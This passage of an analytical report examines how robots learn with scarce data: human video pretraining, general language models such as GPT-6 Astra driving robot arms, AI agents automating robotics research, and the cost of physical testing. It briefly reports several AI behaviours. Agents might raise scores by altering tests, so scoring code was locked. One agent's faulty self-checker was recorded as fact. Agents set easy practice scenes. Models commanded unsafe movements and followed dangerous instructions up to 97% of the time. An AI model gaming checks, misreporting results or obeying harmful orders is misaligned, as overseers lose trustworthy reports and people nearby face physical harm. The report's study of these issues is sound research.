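Neither *EgoScale* nor *ZimaBlue* refutes the conclusion, since both used robot data. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that human video amplifies robot data instead of replacing it. *DexRoam* (2026) directly tested whether human demonstrations could replace robot demonstrations, using mobile robots with two dexterous hands. Policies trained on 50 human demonstrations per task and no robot demonstrations never succeeded. With 25 robot demonstrations added, one of the models tested matched or beat a policy trained on 50 robot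 demonstrations alone. *HumanEgo* and *EgoEngine* show that robots can learn some tasks without robot demonstrations, but both are too narrow to show whether a general-purpose robot could do without them.

A reader of Levine's essay asks how much real data a robot needs. Levine compares robot learning to tennis, and the reader replies that players build most of their skill in drills before facing real opponents. On current evidence, robot data can be a small share of the training data. Zheng and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of human video for every hour of robot recordings in their extra training stage, plus 20 to 100 robot demonstrations for each final task. *ZimaBlue* used about 20 hours of video for every hour of robot data.

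### Better methods or more hours

Some of the experiments change the method while keeping the data fixed, and others do the reverse.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZimaBlue*: 120,000 hours of video added | Robot data and final training | 46.1% | 77.8% |
| *ZimaBlue*: second network added for quick corrections | All pretraining data | 63.9% | 77.8% |
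| *HumanEgo*: 7 minutes of video increased to 30 | Method | 50% | 95% |
| *HumanEgo*: positions of hands and objects added to raw images | 30 minutes of video | 7.5% | 85% |
| *HumanEgo*: extra prediction exercises during training | 8 minutes of video | 37.5% | 57.5% |

In *ZimaBlue*, more video added 31.7 points, over twice as many as the better controller. But more video also meant more training, so the gain is not purely an effect of the data. In *HumanEgo*, by contrast, changing how the software represented the scene turned a nearly useless policy into a good one. The extra prediction tasks helped only when data was scarce, and made no difference with 18 minutes of data or more.

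The large gain from a better description of the scene is encouraging for automated research, since AI agents could write and compare conversion methods on a computer. They could also start with the million hours of first-person video that Build AI has released. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on human video tracked its later score on the robot, which suggests a way to choose between models without testing each one on a robot. But they showed this only for different amounts of data with one method, and they still tested the policies on the robot to compare three ways of representing the hand.

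### New recordings are still real-world data

Video of people is surrogate data, but someone still has to do the physical work, such as cutting cloth or turning a crank, while a camera records it. If pretraining on such video works, data collection moves from robot laboratories to workplaces and becomes cheaper, but it is still necessary. Understanding AI describes start-ups that record people's actions to sell as robot training data, and others that have people work in gloves or exoskeletons to capture more than a camera can.

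Recording people at work could produce data much faster than teleoperating robots. If 1,000 people wore cameras, as in Forethought's plan, in under three working days they could record as many hours as *EgoScale* used, and in three weeks they could match *ZimaBlue*'s 120,000 hours. A laboratory with ten teleoperated robots, each running 40 hours a week, would need 300 weeks to collect 120,000 hours.

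Some useful recordings are harder to make. Kareer and colleagues had people repeat chosen tasks with their hands in view, and reviewers rejected about a tenth of the recordings. *HOST* (2026), a method for learning a skill from one human video, needs training examples in which a person and a robot do the same thing, and these are rare.

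## General-purpose AI models that operate robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a general-purpose model for coding, science and office work, but people soon connected it to robots. Williams traces the idea to OpenAI's launch examples, which included unusually good 3D models of a house and a car's transmission. An OpenAI employee then gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted an impressive picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. If such skill comes from training on text, images and code, the shortage of robot recordings matters much less than the gap in hours suggests.

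### How a language model moves an arm

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for a robot with two arms. At each turn, Astra receives the instruction, images from three cameras and the current position of both grippers. It outputs target values for any of 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An ordinary program checks that the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles and carries out the movement. The next turn begins with new images and a note of how far the gripper ended up from its target, for example 20 mm.

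Astra gets no depth measurements, so it has to estimate distances from the images. An attempt ends after 100 turns at the latest.

Astra chooses the robot's movements itself, whereas the language model in SayCan only planned. A VLA such as π0.5 also chooses movements, and does it much faster, but it must first be trained on robot demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the program between Astra and the motors performs geometric calculations and has no learned components.

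Instead of choosing each movement itself, the model can also write a program that controls the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared the two approaches on a real two-armed robot, with 20 scenes per test. In the harder test, the robot had to pick out a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. It succeeded in 90% of scenes when Astra chose each movement and in 30% when it ran a program that Astra had written. The program failed almost every time on clamps and other oddly shaped objects, because code written in advance has to cover every case.

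### Tests on robot arms

Robocurve, a Y Combinator start-up that builds tests for robots, connected Astra to two real arms. Huxiu reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 managed 8. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials. It often found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the slot, then failed in the last few millimetres. With 20 trials, the true success rates could be from about 75% to nearly 100% for the block and from 1% to 32% for the puzzle, so the difference between the tasks is real despite the small test.

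Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Developers had already entered 40 specialised policies, of which DM0.5 performed best. Astra attempted each task 50 times and had the highest average success rate overall.

| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
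| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra leads only because of the last category. Without it, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised policies did not, and this may have helped most with open-ended instructions. Results differed widely between tasks. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the best specialised policy, but it never inserted a set of tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts.

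Even so, the result is a large improvement over earlier language models. GPT-5.5, using the same program, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues had given language models control of several robot bodies (*Claude plays robotics*). Zhang and colleagues report that those models had success rates between 0% and 5.5% on a standard set of 40 arm tasks.

Astra led by more in other simulated tests. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% success on the 120 tasks of a benchmark called RoboLab, where π0.5, the best VLA listed, scored 28.0%. With ten times as much computing, Astra reached 69.2%. In an Nvidia study of the same tasks, described in Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026), an agent based on Astra scored 74.8% and the best specialised model 51.0%. The size of the lead therefore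 depends considerably on which specialised model Astra is compared with and how much computing it may use.

The most relevant comparison for data scarcity comes from a benchmark of tasks that require a robot to remember what it saw earlier. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) without training on the benchmark's demonstrations. The best policy on the public leaderboard had trained on them and scored 60.8%. Its developers raised that to 75.5% by using nine times more training data. Astra also inserted a peg in 92% of attempts, but the benchmark is designed to test memory, so this task may require less precision than Robocurve's puzzle.

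Companies have improved these models quickly since September. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one rating, in which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. The leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, outscores π0 at odds of about 100 to 1. However, a third of its 800-point lead came from the releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra within eight days, so the five-week figure is a poor basis for long forecasts.

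### A simulated humanoid

A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't face many of the demands of household work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine language models on ten tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

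GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt.

The nine models did badly at housework, getting only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 total attempts. No attempt at the laundry task ended with a garment in the washing machine, though the robot only had to move the clothes there from a chair. GPT-6.2 Astra placed a rigid part accurately in the conveyor task, so poor aim alone probably doesn't explain these failures. Thin dishes and limp clothes are hard to grasp. The laundry result also depends on how well the simulator models cloth.

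### Learning from demonstrations and mistakes

Forethought lists in-context learning as one way AI could come to need less data, and using a general-purpose model to operate a robot tests this directly. Huxiu describes a promising case from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers gave Astra a recording of a person doing a new task and the robot arm completed it on the first attempt.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same ability systematically and found no benefit from demonstrations. Astra succeeded in 22.9% of 340 attempts across 34 tasks without a demonstration, 17.9% with one demonstration given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with a written description of the same movements. Compared with no demonstration, the drop with images and positions could be chance, but the drop with the written description is too large for that. Astra may have already understood the tasks but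 lacked precision, which a demonstration doesn't supply. It may also have copied positions from the demonstration, where the objects were in different places.

Astra was better at correcting its own mistakes. When the researchers shifted the end of every movement by about 10 cm in a random direction, it still picked up the object in three of eight scenes. When they reversed the horizontal axes without explaining the change, it succeeded in four of eight. In one of those attempts, it wrote that it had mixed up forwards and backwards.

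These corrections depend on detailed feedback. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated test in which researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed. The model's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average attempt grew from 32.5 to 58 minutes.

### Thinking time, cost and contact

A model like Astra generates text before each command, and the arm usually stands still meanwhile. For a walking test in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot paused the simulation during every call to the model. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls of 39.86 seconds each:

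250 × 39.86 seconds ≈ 9,965 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

That is over 300 times slower than real time. A real robot would have fallen over during the first call.

In tasks where nothing moves between commands, slowness instead makes the work longer and more expensive. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents running GPT-6.1 Sol controlled many simulated arms at once. The median task took 3.5 hours, although each step was as simple as moving one cube, and the agents spent 58% of their time thinking. They finished many tasks only by retrying. In tasks where one arm passed an object to another, every handover in the median task failed at least once. A simulated arm can pick up a dropped cube and try again, but a failed step on a real production line may break the part.

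The cost of an attempt varies widely. It was $0.39 on the memory tasks and about $5 in Toropov's laboratory. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports $0.94 for Robocurve's tests, less than half the $2.12 for Fable 5.1. On the hardest tasks that Playground tracks on real robots, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten, and each completed task costs about $115 and takes 30 minutes. Most of that goes to failed attempts. A single attempt costs roughly $12 and takes three minutes, so a more reliable model would be far cheaper per completed task even if it were no faster.

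Difficulty with physical contact is the limitation that more computing is least certain to remove. In addition to the trouble with the puzzle and the tubes, Galbot found that Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a hand around an object. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged equipment. A separate danger is that models follow harmful instructions. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that leading models carried out dangerous tasks with a robot arm up to 97% of the time.

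Playground finds rapid progress on precision tasks, where the leading policy's odds rose 21-fold in the three months to November after a year of no measurable change.

### Whether Astra learned from robot data

Accounts of Astra's training conflict. Huxiu says no one trained it specifically for robots. *JustRUA* (2026) places tests of Astra in a line of research on models that receive "no robot training at all". Vedder, however, writes that OpenAI pretrained Astra on egocentric video and teleoperation data, and that this is why it can control robots.

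Some of the evidence for the first account concerns only what the testers did. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) quotes Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, as saying that his company did no training before the model controlled its robot. Zhang and colleagues also say they did no robot-specific training for their evaluation. These statements could both be true even if OpenAI included robot recordings in the original training data. Vedder's claim is no better documented, because he cites Robocurve's test, which shows that Astra can control an arm but not how it learned to.

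OpenAI's statements don't settle whether Astra was trained on teleoperation recordings. *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is consistent with either possibility. According to a spokesperson cited in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the company's researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robot control on video models such as Sora, but changed course when Astra and other general models turned out to work on robots directly. Astra's ability to control robots therefore sounds more like a surprise than the result of a plan to train it on teleoperation. But OpenAI had rebuilt its robotics team in 2024, so it could have had recordings to include.

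Playground offers indirect evidence. Across 21 language models, robot ratings rise with coding-test scores (rank correlation 0.81), as they would if robot skill were largely a by-product of general ability. But a company that improves its coding data may improve its robot data too. GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception, rating 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds against a rival by about nine. The September model rated 317 points lower with only slightly lower coding scores, so most of this excess is new. Playground gives as the likely explanation that companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, but cautions that public results cannot establish the cause.

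Whether Astra was trained on robot data matters a great deal for automated research. If it wasn't, the trained network itself carried over from digital to physical tasks, which is more than Forethought's argument requires. AI systems that made their successors better at coding and spatial reasoning would then also make them better at operating robots, without anyone recording demonstrations of tasks such as folding shirts.

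If Vedder is right, Astra is closer to a very large version of *EgoScale*, and further progress might again depend on how fast people can record themselves and their robots. The recordings would still be useful for robots and tasks that they did not include. Astra's mistakes don't help to decide between the two accounts, because a model would lack experience of contact whether it was trained on text and images or on video of people.

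The original Astra's results are reasonable but so far unconfirmed evidence that digital ability transfers to physical skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's further gains are weaker evidence, since they may come from training aimed at robots.

### Whether general models will replace specialised ones

OpenAI has bet on general-purpose models to operate robots. It disbanded its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers to groups that work on general models. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". The company was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation was not purely a scientific judgement. Wang says that GPT-7 might solve robot intelligence outright next year. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could both reason well and produce good movements.

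Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, disagrees. He argues that Astra is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, which would need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. Test results support part of his case. In the comparison that 新智元 reports, four leading language models followed instructions far better than specialised policies did, but all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. *VICTR* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small trial, in which Astra always identified the right objects but robot-specific policies were better at the physical work.

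These objections apply most strongly when a general model chooses every movement while the robot waits. The model could instead hand control to a specialised policy for the difficult part of a task. When Galbot let Astra and π0.5 share control, they succeeded in 48% of attempts on a subset of RoboDojo tasks and used 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone.

A general model can also help write a robot's control program in advance, so that the robot doesn't have to wait for the model while it works. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes programs that researchers developed with Claude Opus 5.5 for eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. No language model ran during the trials. The programs did far better than the one in Toropov's test, which suggests that his 30% is not a general limit on code, though the tasks were different. In Zhang and colleagues'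 piano experiment, Astra wrote a controller that sent 45 joint commands to two robot hands every 0.05 seconds, and improved it through trials in simulation.

*VICTR* goes further and proposes training small, fast models to imitate the large ones. The large model would supply training data, and the robot would run a specialised policy. This could ease the data shortage for tasks that the large model can already do, even if slowly. For tasks involving tubes, dishes and laundry, the large model has few successful attempts for the small one to copy, so the small model would still need recordings or practice from elsewhere.

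## AI agents that carry out robotics research

Writing a control program is only part of a roboticist's job. In 2026, several groups had AI agents carry out most of the research loop, from choosing an experiment to acting on its result, in simulation and on real robots.

### Language models that write rewards

Earlier systems automated one step of the loop. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes the reward for a simulated task as a short program. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward, and the model revises the program using the training statistics. According to Khandelwal and Gupta, the rewards matched or beat human-written ones on walking and object-handling tasks.

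In the hardest demonstration, a simulated robot hand spun a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on the full spin with the same reward. Policies that skipped either stage could not complete a single cycle. The language model wrote the reward, but the researchers decided to split the training into two stages.

DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up, was meant for real robots. Its language model also chose the settings for domain randomization, such as how widely to vary friction. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) points out that all the revision still happened in simulation and the robot ran only the finished policy.

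### ENPIRE

Xiao and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, moved the loop onto real robots. Their system has four modules:

- Environment resets the scene after each attempt and scores the result.
- Policy Improvement starts the training of a new version of the policy.
- Rollout runs policies on one robot or several.
- Evolution is where coding agents read the logs and the research literature, then rewrite the training code.

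The fleet has eight stations, each with two arms, its own graphics chip and its own agent.

People are involved mainly in the first stage, which sets up the resets and the scoring. They record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and fast the scoring program must be. An agent then writes the program, and people assess it. For fastening a zip tie, the program takes under 150 milliseconds to check from two camera angles whether the strap has passed through the head. For putting a pin in a hole, it combines the camera's view with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper. Agents also write the reset routines, such as one that finds a graphics card in its slot, pulls it out and carries it back to the starting position. The code is then locked so that agents can't raise a score by changing the test.

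The resets make learning easier. In pin insertion, each attempt begins with the gripper already holding the pin above the hole, so the policy has to learn only the last, most delicate part of the task.

In the second stage, the agents work without human help. Each one receives existing training code, internet access and a goal of 50 successes in a row. Its instructions are to study imitation learning, reinforcement learning and combinations of the two. The real-world tasks are pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

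Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. A rollout counts as a success if the robot finishes the task within eight retries. If a robot had eight independent tries, each with a chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99

gives p ≈ 0.44. A policy that failed more often than it succeeded could therefore reach 99%. The real tries are not independent, because the robot observes each failure and can correct for it, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this ability to recover matters in practice. That is reasonable for pins, but a robot that drops a glass does not get a second try.

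Push-T shows how much harder a task can be on a physical robot than in simulation. Three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, wrote control programs for it without training a network. All three solved the simulated version. The Claude and GPT agents reached 95% in about two hours, and the Kimi agent took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction and object movements that vary between trials and between robots. That variation makes it harder for an agent to tell whether its last change helped.

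More robots made the research faster, but not in proportion to their number.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 hours → 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 90 minutes | About 40 minutes | 1.5 hours → 5.3 hours |

Eight robots were a little over twice as fast as one, but used more than three times as much robot time in total. Each robot was also idle for more of that time, because the agents spent longer summarising one another's work. Token use grew in proportion to the number of robots up to four, and faster than that at eight.

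The agents' record of one pin-insertion run lists more than 70 ideas. The biggest single improvement, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding a term to reinforcement learning that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. In a common version of this technique, training looks for the policy that maximises

Q(s, π(s)) − λ‖π(s) − a‖²

where Q estimates the future reward of an action, a is the demonstrated action in state s, and λ sets how strongly the policy must stick to it. Roboticists already used such terms. A correction to the robot's controller added 1.3 points, and a change in how many examples the network trains on at once added 0.9.

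The agents did combine known techniques well. They reached a 100% success rate on pin insertion faster than a leading method in which a person helps during training. They also wrote down what they learned, and new agents given those notes achieved a high success rate on the graphics card task.

### Experiments on simulated robots

In a study by Khandelwal and Gupta, a version of Claude acted as an agent that trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulation, without hardware. The agent ran its experiments in fourteen rounds and spent much of its effort finding out why the simulator froze. Simulating fewer robots only delayed the freezes, so it swapped the types of ground and traced the problem to boxes and stairs.

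The agent also copied four reward terms from openly available code, including one for a regular diagonal gait, and adjusted their weights one at a time. The robot's error in following the commanded speed fell from 0.29 in the eighth round to 0.263 in the twelfth, then did not improve in two more rounds. One setting raised the total reward to a record 174 only because it gave some terms more weight, and it made the speed error worse, so an agent that looked only at the reward would have chosen the wrong policy.

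The researchers chose the robot, the broad topics and the two kinds of policy to compare, and suggested looking at other people's code. They describe the result as a documented research process, not a new version of the learning algorithm.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) reports a failed attempt to raise SmolVLA, a small VLA, from a reported 55% to over 70% on ten simulated tasks. In Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, one agent decides what to change in each round and others carry it out. Yu supplied the target, the test and the rules for accepting an improvement.

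In an early round, the agents combined the parameters of several trained networks and measured 63% success over 100 attempts. Nothing they tried afterwards beat it. Rebalancing the data, training for longer and other ways of merging networks all scored between 47% and 55%. Further tests of the 63% policy, 1,200 attempts in all, then put its success rate at 56.5%. With 100 attempts, the standard error is

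√(0.565 × 0.435 / 100) ≈ 0.05

so a reading 6.5 points too high is nothing unusual. Yu calculates that choosing the best of 27 such readings overstates a policy's success by 9.8 points on average. The operator stopped the campaign after 27 complete rounds over five days.

Yu also tested how well the system chooses between eight saved versions of one policy. Taking the last version gave 60.0% success on tasks held back for the final test. The versions selected by Yu's acceptance rules averaged between 50.0% and 53.9%, slightly below random search at 54.4%. This policy had kept improving throughout training, which is the most favourable case for taking the last version. Still, if an agent can't reliably recognise an improvement, trying more ideas gives it more chances to accept a change that doesn't help.

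### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert, formed two teams of four and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The experiment took place in August 2025, and only one team could use Claude. That team took about half as long as the other on the tasks that both completed. The team without Claude needed a hint from the organisers to connect to its robot.

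*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. On four tasks that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the robot's sensors, Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average. It was about 19 times faster than the team with AI help, which had taken 181 minutes, and about 38 times faster than the team without it, which had taken 361. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told Claude when to move on.

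Claude still did not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. This was the part of the work that depended on how a ball rolls when hit. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball. Ilie and colleagues also note that none of the tasks involved developing a low-level control policy. The large speedup therefore applies to connecting hardware and writing ordinary software, which take up much of a roboticist's time but do not involve robot learning.

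### Robot programs built from engineered parts

Agents can also avoid the data shortage by writing the policy as a program instead of training a network. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) introduced a shared environment for testing this approach. *GaP* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gave the agents more structure. People supplied a library of 51 skills, such as finding an object in an image or planning a path for the arm, along with 3D models of the objects and the range of their possible positions. The agents chose the skills, connected them into a program, tested it in simulation and changed the parts that failed.

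On a popcorn-making task, the first program succeeded 33% of the time. The simulator showed that the gripper was not touching the pan, so the agents replaced the grasping skill. They next had the program look for the pan's handle, and then adjusted where it put the pan down. Within two and a half hours, the success rate in simulation reached 94%.

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the work to the agent. The agent builds a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace and a library of 3D shapes, invents practice tasks and writes a toolbox of functions for solving them. It then gets five trials on the real robot, which take about ten minutes in total. After each trial, it corrects the simulator until a replay of the trial matches what happened, tests several repairs in simulation and chooses one for the next trial. People provide the basic controls and reset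 the scene between trials.

| Project | Task | Agent-built program | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Putting groceries in a basket | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 (existing planning software) |
| Chen and colleagues | Making popcorn | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 (the same software) |
| Chen and colleagues | Turning crates for washing, simulated | 143 of 150 | 148 of 150 (program by a human expert) |
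| Hu and colleagues | Putting four plates in a box | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 (best other agent method) |
| Hu and colleagues | Folding a towel in half | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 (best other agent method) |
| Hu and colleagues | Scanning and storing two objects | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 (best other agent method) |

The towel result is striking because the robot had no demonstrations and the simulated cloth was crude. Hu and colleagues suggest that a rough simulator is good enough when the agent carries over procedures, such as flattening the towel after the fold, instead of a network fitted to the simulator's details. However, their comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage. They gave their own version of ENPIRE the same five trials, whereas the original ran for hours on real robots. A method modelled on DrEureka succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts, but it had no real trials to learn from.

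These programs are also slow. Chen and colleagues' program took 67 seconds to pick up and place one item, while the industry standard is about seven. Each program is limited to the skills it can call. *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026) extends the method to turning over 24 kinds of object with two arms, but people again supplied a 3D model of each one.

Agents' proposals still need to be tested on working machines. Lorica describes a trial at the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, where agents analysed 500 events from working machines and developed three fixes in about ten hours. The company tested the fixes for ten days in customers' warehouses. Two slowed the machines down. The third increased sorting by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its US fleet.

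### Whether practice scores hold up

An agent's results can improve just because it keeps trying until it gets lucky. To separate luck from learning, *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long. The long session was better by 2.9 points for one language model and by 14.5 to 31.9 points for four others. This suggests real progress within a session, although part of the difference arose because short sessions often ended before the agent had submitted any program.

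Agents can also learn things that are false. In one run, an agent wrote a program to check whether it had put an object in the right place. The checker reported success on 699 later rollouts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent had saved its verdict as a fact, so every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

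On real robots, agents could practise each task for up to 12 hours. On all tasks but one, practice ended early after ten successes in a row, which six runs achieved. A person then set up ten new scenes for each of the six resulting policies. Only one policy succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four each. The agents had reset the scenes themselves during practice and rarely created difficult ones. On Push-T, for example, 10 of one agent's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. ENPIRE's agents also write their own reset routines, so its 99% success rate might be lower in scenes that a person sets up.

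### Whether any agent found a more data-efficient way to learn

These agents adjusted rewards and settings, combined published techniques or wrote the policy directly as code. None of them discovered a learning algorithm that requires far less data, and Forethought's argument depends on AI systems doing so.

SEAR comes closest to testing whether automated research can overcome data scarcity. In one mode, an agent collects successful rollouts from its own control programs, then chooses the data and the training recipe to train π0.5 further. Across 305 simulated tasks, the trained policy beat the program it had learned from on 15, tied on 164 and did worse on 126. In the hardest group of tasks, it succeeded 20.8% of the time when it had fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% when it had at least 300. Difficult tasks also yield fewer successful demonstrations, so the shortage of data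 does not explain the whole difference. Still, the agents were free to look for a recipe that worked with so few demonstrations and did not find one.

The best evidence of learning from little real data comes from agents that write programs. Hu and colleagues' agent needed ten minutes of robot time per task. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to type on a number pad with a 22-joint robot hand in two and a half hours, practising only on the real hand. It then typed 300 digits at about five a second with one mistake. In both cases, the language model itself learned efficiently by drawing on its existing knowledge of geometry, robots and code, but it followed a procedure that people had designed. Better models also achieve better results with the same procedure. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate of Hu and colleagues' method on simulated scanning tasks from 67% to 82%.

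These projects leave open whether agents can find better learning algorithms, because no one asked the agents to look for them. The goal was nearly always a higher success rate on particular tasks, and most searches lasted hours or days. A direct test would set a target success rate and reward agents for reaching it with fewer demonstrations, on tasks they had not seen during the search. Most of that work could run in simulation.

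Tuning known methods may also help more than expected. Kim and colleagues used familiar techniques to make learning from text five times as data-efficient, and agents are well suited to searching for improvements of this kind. Ten independent improvements of 30% each would make learning about 14 times as data-efficient, if their effects multiplied. In ENPIRE's pin-insertion run, however, a few ideas accounted for most of the progress, and later ones added much less as the policy's success rate approached 100%.

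## How physical testing limits the pace of robotics research

An AI agent can write a change to a training method in minutes, but someone still has to test whether it helps. Inference Magazine argues that, because of this testing, fast progress in AI research may not carry over to robots. A company can test a better language model or automated AI researcher entirely on computers, but testing a better robot algorithm requires real machines, which are slow and expensive to use.

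World Labs points out that a real robot cannot run faster than real time and sits idle for part of the day while people reset objects, clear up after failures and maintain the machine. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) calls evaluation the main bottleneck in improving robot policies. It cites an earlier project in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) likewise argues that the difficulty of measuring real performance slows development.

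### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose that one policy folds shirts successfully 90% of the time and a new one 95% of the time. The new policy fails half as often, which would matter a great deal in a laundry. The number of trials of each policy needed to detect the difference is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The answer is about 435. At two minutes a trial, the comparison takes

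2 policies × 435 trials × 2 minutes = 1,740 minutes = 29 hours

of robot time.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each policy | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 | 1.3 hours |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 6 hours |
| 90% and 95% | 435 | 29 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 | 310 hours |

Large improvements to a bad policy take few trials to detect, so testing becomes the main burden only when robots are nearly good enough to work. Most published comparisons use far too few trials for that stage. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 10 to 60. With 30 trials of each policy, one with a 90% success rate would do at least as well as one with a 95% success rate about three times in ten.

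Proving reliability takes longer still. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs n failure-free trials, where

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

or 100 hours. If the robot fails once along the way, the total rises to about 4,700 trials.

Automated research would make this worse in one respect, because AI agents can produce far more ideas than people. If agents tested 1,000 useless changes at the 5% significance level, about 25 would look like real improvements. Keeping the risk of any false positive in the batch to 5% would require about 1,330 trials of each new policy. Testing all 1,000 policies would then take five robot-years, even if every comparison used the same trials of the old policy.

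### What a fixed share of testing would do

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. Imagine a ten-week research cycle with four weeks of robot tests and six weeks of everything else, so that f is 0.4. If AI made the other work ten times as fast, the cycle would take 4.6 weeks, and tests would fill 87% of it. If AI made the other work instant, the cycle would still take four weeks, a speedup of only 2.5.

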